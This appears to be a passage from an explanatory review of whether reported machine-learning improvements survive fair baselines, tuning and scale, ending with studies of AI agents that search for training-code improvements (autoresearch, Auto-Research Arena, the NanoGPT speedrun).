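The best learning rates differ because the methods start at points where the loss has different curvature. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction is roughly λw²/2, where w is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is then λw, and a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step lands farther from the minimum than the last. On the 0.6-billion-weight model, the curvature at PiSSA's starting point was about ten times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was about a tenth of LoRA's.

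*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar result on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests. Only one variant, RaSA, had a significantly higher peak score than plain LoRA (81.37 against 79.66).

Small gains may still be real. Lee and colleagues compared only four variants with LoRA at 13 billion weights, and the best results differed by up to 1.81 points. They did not test another variant, LoRA-One, but note that its developers reported a gain of about 2% after tuning learning rates thoroughly. Some variants may have other benefits, such as making a model forget less of what it already knew.

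### Faster solvers in physics and engineering

Many scientific papers claim that a trained model solves a problem faster than classical software. Classical solvers can usually trade accuracy for speed. For example, a program that simulates a fluid on a two-dimensional grid does about an eighth of the work with half as many grid points per side and twice the time step. Comparing an approximate learned solver with a classical one set to high accuracy can therefore show a large speedup that a coarser grid would also have given.

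McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. They found that 60 of the papers (79%) used weak baselines (cited in Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*).

Their review prompted a similar audit of topology optimization, in which software decides where to place material so that a part is, for example, as stiff as possible. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (Yang and Wang, 2026) randomly sampled 57 articles, 28 of which claimed a speedup. Language models applying fixed rules judged that 8 of the 28 (29%) gave no evidence that the two methods being compared produced equally good designs. When Yang and Wang reviewed the articles themselves under the same rules, they counted 11 (39%).

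They also re-ran released code, including Optimize Any Topology, a model that generates finished designs.

| Comparison | Speedup over classical software |
|---|---|
| Published timings | 134× |
| Both released programs on the same computer | 78.6× |
| A more efficient program for the same classical algorithm | 18.6× |
| The efficient program, stopped once its design was as stiff | 3.47× |

The learned method was still faster, but more efficient classical code reduced its speedup about fourfold, and requiring only equal quality reduced it about another fivefold. The comparison was fair in that every component of the classical program predated the learned method. But Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after seeing the runs, which gives the classical program its best case.

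### Outdated baselines in graph learning

Graph learning trains models on networks, such as scientific papers linked by citations. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, November 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly lower than an earlier paper had reported for the same method.

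This rate may overstate how often results fall short, because it counts every paper with at least one shortfall. The average paper contributed about 31 results. If each had an independent 3.5% chance of falling short, about 67% of papers (1 − 0.965³¹) would contain at least one shortfall. Shortfalls probably cluster in certain papers, so the true share of weak results may be well above 3.5%, and on one dataset it was 29.6%.

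Ritzert also compares each score with the best of all earlier ones and does not correct for the number of comparisons, so a fair re-run will often fall short of the luckiest published run. Some of the papers may also have used different test procedures. But many of the gaps are too large for luck alone to explain. In 38.5% of cases, the better published score would have closed at least half of the method's distance to the best result on that dataset.

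Papers also often omitted a simpler baseline. In 57.3% of papers that used the small Cornell dataset, no reported graph method beat the best known result from an ordinary neural network, which ignores the graph's links.

### Earlier audits

Researchers found similar problems well before today's language models. In 2017, according to Lee and colleagues, Melis and colleagues showed that better tuning explained two published improvements to the older LSTM design, and that the standard LSTM performed best once all the models were tuned fairly. In 2019, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined 18 neural recommender systems, which suggest products or films. According to Yang and Wang, the team could reproduce only 7 with reasonable effort, and simple rules often beat 6 of those. Lucic and colleagues (2018) found that no variant of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic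 images, consistently beat an early version. Musgrave and colleagues (2020) found at best marginal progress over several years in metric learning, which trains models to judge how similar two items are.

### Why the rates have no meaningful average

| Field and audit | What the auditors counted | Count | How they chose cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Hochlehnert and colleagues | Models built on R1-Distill without a clear gain across tests | 9 of 10 | Recent public models |
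| Reasoning, Chandak and colleagues | Papers that understated the starting score | Most of 7 | Popularity on social media |
| Factuality, Amatya and colleagues | Methods that did not reproduce in full | 5 of 5 | A mix of training approaches |
| LoRA, Lee and colleagues | Papers with a fixed learning rate | 46 of 64 (72%) | 54 conference and journal papers, 10 preprints |
| Differential equations, McGreivy and Hakim | Papers with a weak baseline | 60 of 76 (79%) | Systematic review |
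| Topology optimization, Yang and Wang | Speed claims without evidence of equal quality | 8 of 28 (29%), or 11 of 28 (39%) | Random sample |
| Graph learning, Ritzert | Papers with at least one score below an earlier published one | 67.1% | 885 papers found through citation links |
| Recommender systems, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | Methods that were hard to reproduce or often lost to simple rules | 17 of 18 (94%) | Papers from major conferences |

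Some auditors counted papers and others counted methods or single claims, and the faults they counted range from missing evidence to a model that did not improve. They also chose their cases differently. Chandak and colleagues picked papers whose surprising results had made them popular, and Hochlehnert and colleagues started their study because they saw a growing number of inconsistent claims. Such samples probably contain more failures than the field as a whole. Yang and Wang, who used the only random sample, found the lowest rate in the table, but they also counted a narrower fault. The rows are not all independent, because Chandak and colleagues took some of their corrected scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

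Even within one field, the share of weak comparisons is not the share of methods that fail. If w is the share of claims with a weak baseline, a is the failure rate among those claims, and b is the failure rate among the rest, the overall failure rate is

w · a + (1 − w) · b

In McGreivy and Hakim's count for differential equations, 79% of claims are weakly supported (w = 0.79). Suppose 10% of the other claims fail (b = 0.1). The overall failure rate is then 42% if half of the weakly supported claims fail, and 73% if 90% of them do. The count doesn't include a, the share of weakly supported claims that fail, and measuring it requires re-running the methods.

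Yang and Wang re-ran eight topology optimization methods. Two kept their speed advantage, two kept a smaller one, two were slower than classical software, and two did not allow a fair comparison.

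## When do gains found in small models carry over to large ones?

A gain found in a small model stays the same in a large one if the old and new methods improve at the same rate with added compute. If their rates differ, the gain can grow, shrink or become a loss. Small experiments can therefore overstate or understate the gain at larger scale, and poor tuning can make a gain appear to grow or shrink with scale when it doesn't.

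### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit it to the results of many training runs. The usual form is the one that Volkova and colleagues used for optimizers:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited data.

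Gundlach and colleagues take their constants from Chinchilla, an influential 2022 study: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With ten times as many weights and tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so the second model needs 100 times the compute. If a developer always chooses the best N and D for the available compute C, the formula simplifies to a power law:

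L = E + K · C^(−p)

where K is a constant and p = αβ/(α + β), about 0.15 here. A larger p means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

### How a gain can change with compute

Suppose the old method follows E + a · C^(−p) and a new method follows E + b · C^(−q). Setting the old method's loss at compute C equal to the new method's loss at C/f(C) gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/q) · C^(1 − p/q)

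If p and q are equal, the gain does not depend on C. If q is larger than p, the gain grows with C, and if q is smaller, the gain shrinks and eventually falls below 1×. The following invented examples all use an old method with p = 0.1.

| New method's q | Gain in a small test | With 100× the compute | With 10,000× | With 1,000,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.50× | 1.50× | 1.50× | 1.50× |
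| 0.110 | 1.50× | 2.28× | 3.47× | 5.27× |
| 0.095 | 1.50× | 1.18× | 0.92× | 0.72× |
| 0.110 | 0.80× | 1.22× | 1.85× | 2.81× |

The small test can't distinguish between the first three methods, although the third would waste compute in a large run. It rejects the fourth, which would be almost three times as efficient as the old method at the largest scale. Raising the acceptance threshold would reject more methods like the third, but also more like the fourth.

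### Most gains stayed constant, but the largest grew

Gundlach and colleagues first measured gains on a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They changed one component at a time and compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
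| Normalizing before instead of after each part of a layer | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67× |
| One common learning-rate schedule instead of another | Under 1.05× |

To test whether such gains depend on scale, they trained a modern Transformer and a "retro" version with four components reverted, at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million weights. The fitted scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the retro one, so the combined gain hardly changed over this range. AdamW's advantage over SGD was also roughly constant. They did not run this test on every component separately, so one component's gain could have grown while another's shrank by an offsetting amount. The small difference in exponents would still raise the combined gain by about 60% if it persisted over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

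The comparison with the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time, gave a very different result. Its exponent was only 0.067. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as efficient at 4.4. (Epoch AI's figures of 6.3× and 26× appear to come from an earlier version of this work.)

Both numbers come from fitted curves, and the higher one seems to lie beyond the LSTM data. On those curves, an LSTM needs roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a loss of 4.4. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights and trained on 40 tokens per weight, which takes only about 10¹⁷ operations. The Transformer's fitted advantage at 10¹⁷ operations is about 14×, so the advantage roughly doubled within the range of the LSTM runs, and the rest of the growth is extrapolated.

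### Gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9×, far below the 21.7× they got by multiplying the separate gains. The 21.7× includes the change from the LSTM to the Transformer. Without that change, the separate gains of the modern Transformer's four components multiply to 3.55×, but the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one.

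They suggest that removing one component from a modern recipe can do extra damage because the remaining components no longer work well together. Two changes may also have nearly the same effect, as GeGLU and SwiGLU do.

Part of the shortfall comes from measuring the combined gains with curves fitted across model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training runs instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one and 5.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. These figures imply that the retro Transformer was about 2.2 times as efficient as the LSTM, which lowers the predicted total to 3.55 × 2.2, or about 7.8×. The gains still do not fully multiply, but the measured 5.9× is much closer to the predicted 7.8× than 7.9× is to 21.7×. Anyone who adopts several separately tested changes should therefore test them together too.

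### How much of the history is extrapolation?

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for 3,360× of that at the scale of a 2023 model:

- 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7× from a better balance between model size and data
- 2.6× from changes whose gains they treat as constant

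The first two items make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that most of the historical gain depended on growing compute.

The calculation extends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 100,000 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the total across that range, but the size of the total is very uncertain.

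A rule derived from small experiments can waste more compute as models grow. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing model size much faster than data. The Chinchilla study later found that the two should grow at about the same rate. If its formula is correct, switching to the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ operations, 1.2 at 10²⁰, and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²². Later researchers traced the original mistake partly to details that matter most in small models, such as whether to count word embeddings among a model's weights.

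Some gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may also grow. They credit mixture of experts with a factor of 2, based on other studies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a group that researches the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies, one with an estimate of 7× at 10²² operations and the other with 20× at 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain rises with compute.

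### Rankings across ten architectures

The LSTM is an old design, but newer alternatives to the Transformer can also fall behind at larger sizes. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained more than 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion weights. All of them trained on the same amount of text. The standard Transformer improved fastest as compute increased, although it was not always the best at a given size. Four of the families show the range of outcomes:

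| Final loss | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| Transformer with gated activations | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The Evolved Transformer, which was produced by an automated search, adds convolutions (weighted sums over neighboring tokens). It was slightly ahead at the tiny size (about 16 to 26 million weights) and clearly behind at the XL size (2.2 to 2.9 billion). On SuperGLUE, it was also 0.9 points ahead at the small size but 3.2 points behind at XL.

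The gated version's advantage in loss fell from 0.12 at the tiny size to zero at XL, but scale may not be the only reason. The tiny gated model had 26 million weights, compared with 16 million for the standard one, while at XL the two had almost the same number. The gated model still scored higher on SuperGLUE at XL, 82.9 against 81.5.

Tay and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might have helped some designs at larger sizes, and warn that they scaled up their largest mixture of experts poorly. Their results therefore show that, under a shared recipe, rankings at one size don't reliably carry over to another, but not that every design that fell behind is fundamentally limited.

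### Is the problem small size or poor tuning?

Many researchers think scaling laws are unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than 100 million weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, argue that poor tuning is usually the cause. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried random combinations of hyperparameters and kept the best result.

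| Combinations tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Still too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | A clear law, but weak predictions for larger models |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Other choices mattered less. How weights were counted, for example, made little difference. A recognizable scaling law appeared even without lowering the learning rate at the end of training, though lowering it made predictions much more accurate.

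Small models need more tuning because fewer combinations work well for them. With 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. With 134 million, 28.1% did. If a share s of combinations is good enough, the chance of finding at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

At least one of four tries therefore succeeds 28% of the time with the smaller model and 73% with the larger one. A 95% chance of at least one success takes 37 tries with the smaller model and 10 with the larger one.

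Lourie and colleagues found that the number of effective hyperparameters, γ, also dropped toward 1 as models grew. Near the best settings, the loss changes sharply in some directions and barely at all in others. γ is the number of sharp directions, and only these need careful tuning. The expected error after M random tries falls roughly as M^(−2/γ), so quadrupling the number of tries cuts the error to a sixteenth if γ is 1 but only halves it if γ is 4.

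Large models still need careful settings when the aim is to compare two good methods. If a token averages about four characters, 0.1 bits per character is a difference of about 0.28 in the loss per token. That is seven times the 0.04 lead that a Muon variant had over AdamW at 8 billion weights, so a setting can be "near the best" by this standard and still hide the whole gain from a new optimizer.

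Poor tuning can also create a false trend. A method tuned badly at small sizes, where tuning matters most, will have too high a loss there and will seem to improve faster with scale than it does. Gundlach and colleagues chose learning rates separately for each architecture, trying eight at each of 11 widths. But they used short runs and left most other settings fixed. They acknowledge that more thorough tuning could narrow the gap between the LSTM and the Transformer or change how it scales.

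### A test with a known answer

Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to normalize, or rescale, the numbers passing through a Transformer. The field took nearly three years to settle this question. The original design normalized after adding each layer's output to its input (post-norm). Most later designs normalize the layer's input instead (pre-norm), which makes deep models easier to train.

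The comparison covered 128 combinations of settings for pre-norm at each of three model sizes: 4, 34 and 134 million weights. For post-norm, it covered 511, 512 and 128 combinations at those sizes, respectively. Compute rises with the square of model size if data grows in proportion, so one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 at 4 million. The whole comparison took about as much compute as five runs with a billion weights.

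Before comparing the designs, the researchers checked four things:

1. They checked whether the best results followed the statistical pattern expected near an optimum. Pre-norm's did so readily, while post-norm's did so only among the very best runs.
2. They checked whether good settings became more common with size. The improvement was pronounced for pre-norm and slight for post-norm.
3. They compared loss with scores on several easy tasks. Both designs followed the same relationship.
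4. They tested whether the laws fitted at 4 and 34 million weights predicted the results at 134 million. The prediction was excellent for pre-norm and reasonable for post-norm.

Pre-norm improved faster with model size over the tested range, even though post-norm had received more tuning. The researchers thus reached the accepted answer with modest compute, but they knew it in advance, and extrapolation alone would not have settled the question. Post-norm eventually won in the extrapolation if they fitted each design with its own irreducible loss, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two shared one value. They chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better near the tested sizes.

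### Why long extrapolations fail

The irreducible loss causes trouble because small models are still far above it. Two invented curves show how little the available data may constrain it:

- L = 1.5 + 1.5 · x^(−0.10)
- L = 1.9 + 1.1 · x^(−0.152)

Here x is compute relative to the smallest run. The two predictions differ by at most 0.017 for x between 1 and 100, but by 0.16 at x = 1,000,000, which is far more than most gains from new methods. Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem in practice when they fitted several laws to independent samples of 128 runs on models with 4 to 34 million weights. Their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely.

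Extrapolating the gain itself avoids this difficulty if both methods share one irreducible loss, but it still magnifies noise. Suppose researchers measure the logarithm of a gain at compute C₁ and C₂, each time with standard error s, and draw a straight line through the two points to predict the gain at C₃. The prediction's standard error is

s · √((1 + t)² + t²)

where t = log(C₃/C₂) / log(C₂/C₁). If the second test uses 100 times the compute of the first and the final run uses 10,000 times more again, t is 2. An error of 5% in each measurement then becomes about 18%. A predicted gain of 1.2× would have a 95% interval from about 0.84× to 1.7×, so the new method might well be worse than the old one. This calculation also assumes that the trend stays straight.

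Tests at widely separated sizes are more informative than several tests at similar sizes, because they make t smaller. Lourie and colleagues recommend using a few well-separated sizes for this kind of comparison and holding one back to check the prediction.

### Carrying settings to larger models

Running hundreds of trials on the largest models is too expensive, so researchers need rules for adjusting hyperparameters as models grow. They can use μP when increasing width. Each output of a hidden layer is a sum over its inputs, so doubling the width doubles the number of terms. AdamW's updates tend to push those terms in the same direction, so an unchanged learning rate would alter the output twice as much. μP therefore halves AdamW's learning rate for that layer's weights when the width doubles.

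Other optimizers need other rules. Qiu and colleagues derive a learning rate for Muon that is proportional to

√(outputs/inputs)

Muon's best learning rate for a square matrix does not change with the model's width, whereas AdamW's rule divides the learning rate by the factor by which width grows. If a team widened a model eightfold and applied AdamW's rule to Muon, the learning rate would be eight times too small. Such mistakes probably explain much of why optimizer speedups shrank as models grew in earlier tests.

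μP can save a lot of tuning. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes an early experiment in which researchers tuned a model with 40 million weights and reused its settings at 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% of the compute needed to pretrain the large model. But μP does not guarantee that settings carry over to a different batch size or training length.

Settings tuned on a small model can also fail when the larger model is much deeper. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that a deep image model trained poorly when researchers used μP to transfer the learning rate from a small, much shallower model. The training images changed too, so depth may not have been the only cause.

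Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, extend these rules to depth, batch size and training length. With AdamW, for example, they multiply the learning rate by

√(batch ratio / data ratio)

Training on 16 times as much data with the same batch size therefore calls for a quarter of the learning rate.

They also chose separate settings for different parts of a small model with 50 million weights, which made training 2.3 times as efficient as with the best shared settings. When they reused both sets of settings in training with about 600 times the compute, the gain fell to 1.32 times. The separate settings may have carried over imperfectly, or larger models may gain less from fine adjustments, as the results of Lourie and colleagues suggest.

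### Predicting task scores

Even when a model's loss can be predicted accurately, its performance on tasks may not be. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or got worse over at least part of the range.

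The choice of held-out text could also reverse a comparison. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on one dataset seemed to improve faster on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models trained on another. The order flipped when they measured loss on computer code.

The 39% measures how often a simple curve links loss to task scores, not how often new methods succeed. A better method could still win on a task whose scores are hard to predict. Some tasks may also have looked unpredictable because the tested models were too similar. In one set of results, the reading test BoolQ showed no trend, but a trend appeared among models with a wider range of losses.

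Lourie and colleagues (2026) make the more hopeful assumption that models trained on the same data have similar abilities if their losses are equal. This held for the two Transformers in their normalization test, but it can fail for less similar designs. Tay and colleagues compared a standard Transformer with an MLP-Mixer, which replaces some of the attention with a fixed way of mixing tokens, and both reached a loss of 1.61. After further training on the tasks, the Transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE and the MLP-Mixer 58.9.

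### False passes and false rejections

Tests on a small model sometimes favor the wrong choice for a larger one, even when the two are close in size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. Repeating it 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times in a model with 35 million weights, but at 80 million weights, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. This may be because a larger model can memorize repeated text more easily. Architecture changes can fail more abruptly. HybridNorm, for example, passed a test at 1.2 billion weights but would not train at 3 billion.

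Wrongly rejecting an idea that would help at larger scale is a harder mistake to find, because researchers rarely return to an idea that failed. Canon layers are a possible example. They take a learned weighted sum of the internal values for each token and the three before it, then add the result to that token's values. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that their benefit was mostly invisible in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. After 1 to 2 trillion tokens, Canon models beat ordinary Transformers in all eight matched comparisons. If neither design were better and the comparisons were independent, this would happen about once in 256 times.

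At 8 billion weights, Canon layers saved about 30% of the tokens needed to reach a given score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. That is a gain of about 1.4×. But the improvement in average task score did not grow with model size:

| Weights and training tokens | Ordinary Transformer (%) | With Canon layers (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 1.0 |
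| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 0.8 |

The shorter experiment may have missed a gain that was already there. Allen-Zhu, who invented Canon and ran these tests, attributes the miss to noise between seeds, though the longer runs also used better training data. Each run at the largest size cost about $100,000, so the comparisons varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with different seeds.

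Allen-Zhu had first found the benefit in a much smaller experiment, using models with fewer than 100 million weights and artificial tasks designed to test specific skills. A small experiment can be more sensitive than a larger one if it measures the skill that the change improves.

Some rankings hold across a large change in model size. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) used results from 512 models with 1 million weights each to predict which mixtures of training data would work best at 1 billion weights. The predictions put 93.7% of pairs of mixtures in the right order. But many of those pairs may have been easy to separate, so the method could still struggle to choose among the best few mixtures.

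## Do improvements found by AI agents hold up better?

AI agents can now propose and test changes to training code with little human help, but it is unclear whether their improvements fail less often than human-designed ones. Nobody appears to have re-tested both under the same protocol. Many of the agents' improvements hold up in repeat runs, and some carry over to models several times larger. Others depend on the length of the training run, a particular dataset or a flaw in the starting code, as human-designed changes often do.

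### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let a coding agent experiment for two days on the training code of a small language model. He calls the system autoresearch. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. Together, the changes cut training time on a larger model by about 11%.

The experiments used a private version of autoresearch and nanochat, Karpathy's open code for training small language models. nanochat's leaderboard ranks recipes by how long eight GPUs need to train a model that beats the 2019 model GPT-2 on CORE, an average of 22 tests. The agent worked on a 12-layer model, which nanochat's documentation compares in size to GPT-1 (about 120 million weights). Karpathy then moved the changes to a 24-layer model with roughly 700 million weights, not counting word embeddings.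 nanochat's *Leaderboard* lists 2.02 hours for the old recipe and 1.80 for the new one.

Karpathy trained the larger model seven times with the old recipe and five times with the new one. The old recipe's average CORE score was 0.2571, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, and three of the seven runs scored below GPT-2's 0.2565. The new recipe averaged 0.2690 with about 8% less training text. If scores vary as much under the new recipe as under the old one, the difference is about four standard errors, so the combined gain is unlikely to be luck.

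Whether each individual change helped is less certain. A test that accepts 3% of useless changes would accept about 20 out of 700 even if none of them worked. The result on the larger model makes it very unlikely that all 20 were false positives, but it doesn't show which ones helped.

Some of the gain may also come from adjusting settings that nobody had tuned as thoroughly before. That still helps people who train with nanochat, but a better-tuned codebase might gain little. To confirm the gain independently, other researchers would have to give the old recipe a comparable amount of ordinary tuning, then run both recipes with fresh seeds in another codebase. A test on a much larger model would be even more informative. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain from 37 autoresearch experiments on his company's data, but he applied the tool to a different problem,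 so his result does not confirm Karpathy's 20 changes.

Moving from 12 to 24 layers is a real test, because nanochat settings do not always carry over to larger models. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a batch size of about 0.5 million tokens, tuned on the 12-layer model, was too small for a 26-layer model, which did better with a million. He then added a rule that calculates the batch size from the number of layers.

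Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that the agent cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours in a second round. He had told it to look for ideas in the code of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model quickly. Some of the successful changes added new architecture code, including an extra connection between layers, so the agent did more than adjust settings.

### Gains that depend on the starting code or the score

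An agent can produce a large gain by fixing something that was slow only in its own test environment. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 1,197 agent trials on three small training tasks, and the agents kept 45 changes. Results improved by 0.81% on one task and 4.59% on another. On the third, which used nanochat's 12-layer model, the CORE score rose 38.7%, from 0.1618 to 0.2244.

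Part of that rise came from an agent switching some layers from a slow attention routine to a faster one, which let each run process more text within its fixed time limit. Someone whose installation already used the fast routine would not get that part of the gain. Ning and colleagues do not say how large this part was, and their starting score came from a single run.

Which change comes out best can also depend on the choice of score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find a better mix of training data for a model with 2 billion weights that answers questions about images. The best of 19 mixes raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 58.8% to 62.8%. The same benchmarks guided the search, so some of the gain may be specific to them. Run 11 came first when the scores were averaged the agent's way, but run 5 did when they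 were averaged the company's way.

One benchmark's grading program also rejected correct answers when a blank line followed the letter of the chosen option. Under the faulty program, one of the agent's mixes scored 64.6% and the baseline scored 69.2%. After the repair, the mix scored 77.6% and the baseline 76.0%. The agent found the bug itself, but only after running experiments to fix the apparent weakness by changing the training data.

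### Programs found in ten minutes, trained for an hour

Agents usually search with very short training runs because they need many of them. In October 2026, *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues) tested what happens when the winning programs train for longer. The agents received a reference program for a model with 50 million weights and worked toward nine separate goals, such as using less training text or less memory. Each search allowed 100 experiments of up to ten minutes, all with the same seed, and a candidate counted only if its prediction error stayed below 1.05 bits per byte.

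Chen and colleagues then took six winning programs and trained each from scratch for an hour, alongside the reference.

| Goal of the search | Search method | Lead lasted until | Error after 60 minutes (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less training time | Sequential Search | About 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Less training time | AutoScientists | About 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Fewer tokens | GEAR | About 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
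| Fewer tokens | Sequential Search | About 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Fewer updates | AutoScientists | Not given | 0.9409 |
| Fewer updates | Sequential Search | Not given | 0.9365 |
| None (reference program) | None | | 0.9295 |

The four programs with a listed time stayed ahead for four to five times the length of the original experiments. After 30 minutes, the GEAR program had reached an error of 0.9593 with 43% fewer tokens than the reference needed. By the end of the hour, all six programs were behind.

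Learning-rate schedules probably exaggerate both GEAR's early lead and its later deficit. GEAR's program had lowered its learning rate to the minimum after about 27 minutes, so it had little room to improve after that. The reference improved from 0.9593 to 0.9295 in the last 12 minutes, so at 30 minutes it was probably still in the middle of its schedule. Retuning both schedules for 30 minutes, and again for 60, would give a fairer comparison.

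The ideas carried over better than the complete programs. In a new search with one-hour runs, an agent could choose, combine and alter the earlier discoveries. The resulting program reached an error of 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the reference at the same model size. The agent searched at the same run length used for the comparison, so the gain did not have to carry over to a different schedule. The reference did not get a comparable search, so some of the difference may come from tuning.

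### Choices that reversed on a larger model

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent that spent about ten weeks designing an unusual image-recognition model. The agent tested more than 100 changes, one at a time, and kept those that improved the score. It began with models of up to about 6 million weights on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 10 types of image. Later it moved to 22 million weights and CIFAR-100, which has 100 types.

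Three of its earlier choices were wrong for the larger model. All three concern techniques that make training harder so that a model memorizes less.

| Technique | Effect at 5.8 million weights (points) | Effect at 22 million weights (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends pairs of training images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Label smoothing | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Drop-path, which randomly skips parts of the network | −0.46 | +0.60 |

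The agent carried its old settings over to the new scale and re-tested them only after the researchers told it to retune the recipe for that scale. It then needed several experiments to recover.

Model size may not be the main cause of the reversals. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so even a model of the same size is more likely to memorize them. The label smoothing result could also be noise. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.2 points, not counting variation between training runs. The research brief had suggested tests with several seeds, but the agent never proposed one.

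The agent's success rate fell as the task became harder. It kept between 32% and 38% of its changes on the two CIFAR datasets, but only 2 of 18 (11%) on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset. Those two changes raised accuracy by 0.26 points, from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the model grew by 20%, from 22.2 to 26.6 million weights. This is weak evidence of a better design because the gain is small, comes from single runs, and came with a larger model.

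### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, studied the public history of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This is a 31-fold speedup, with an average gain of about 4.6% per record.

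By April 2026, the official history credited four records to AI agents, each jointly with a human. One agent improved how the GPUs share work, and two others sped up low-level code. The fourth changed the training schedule and found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate in originality, but found them similar to recent human records.

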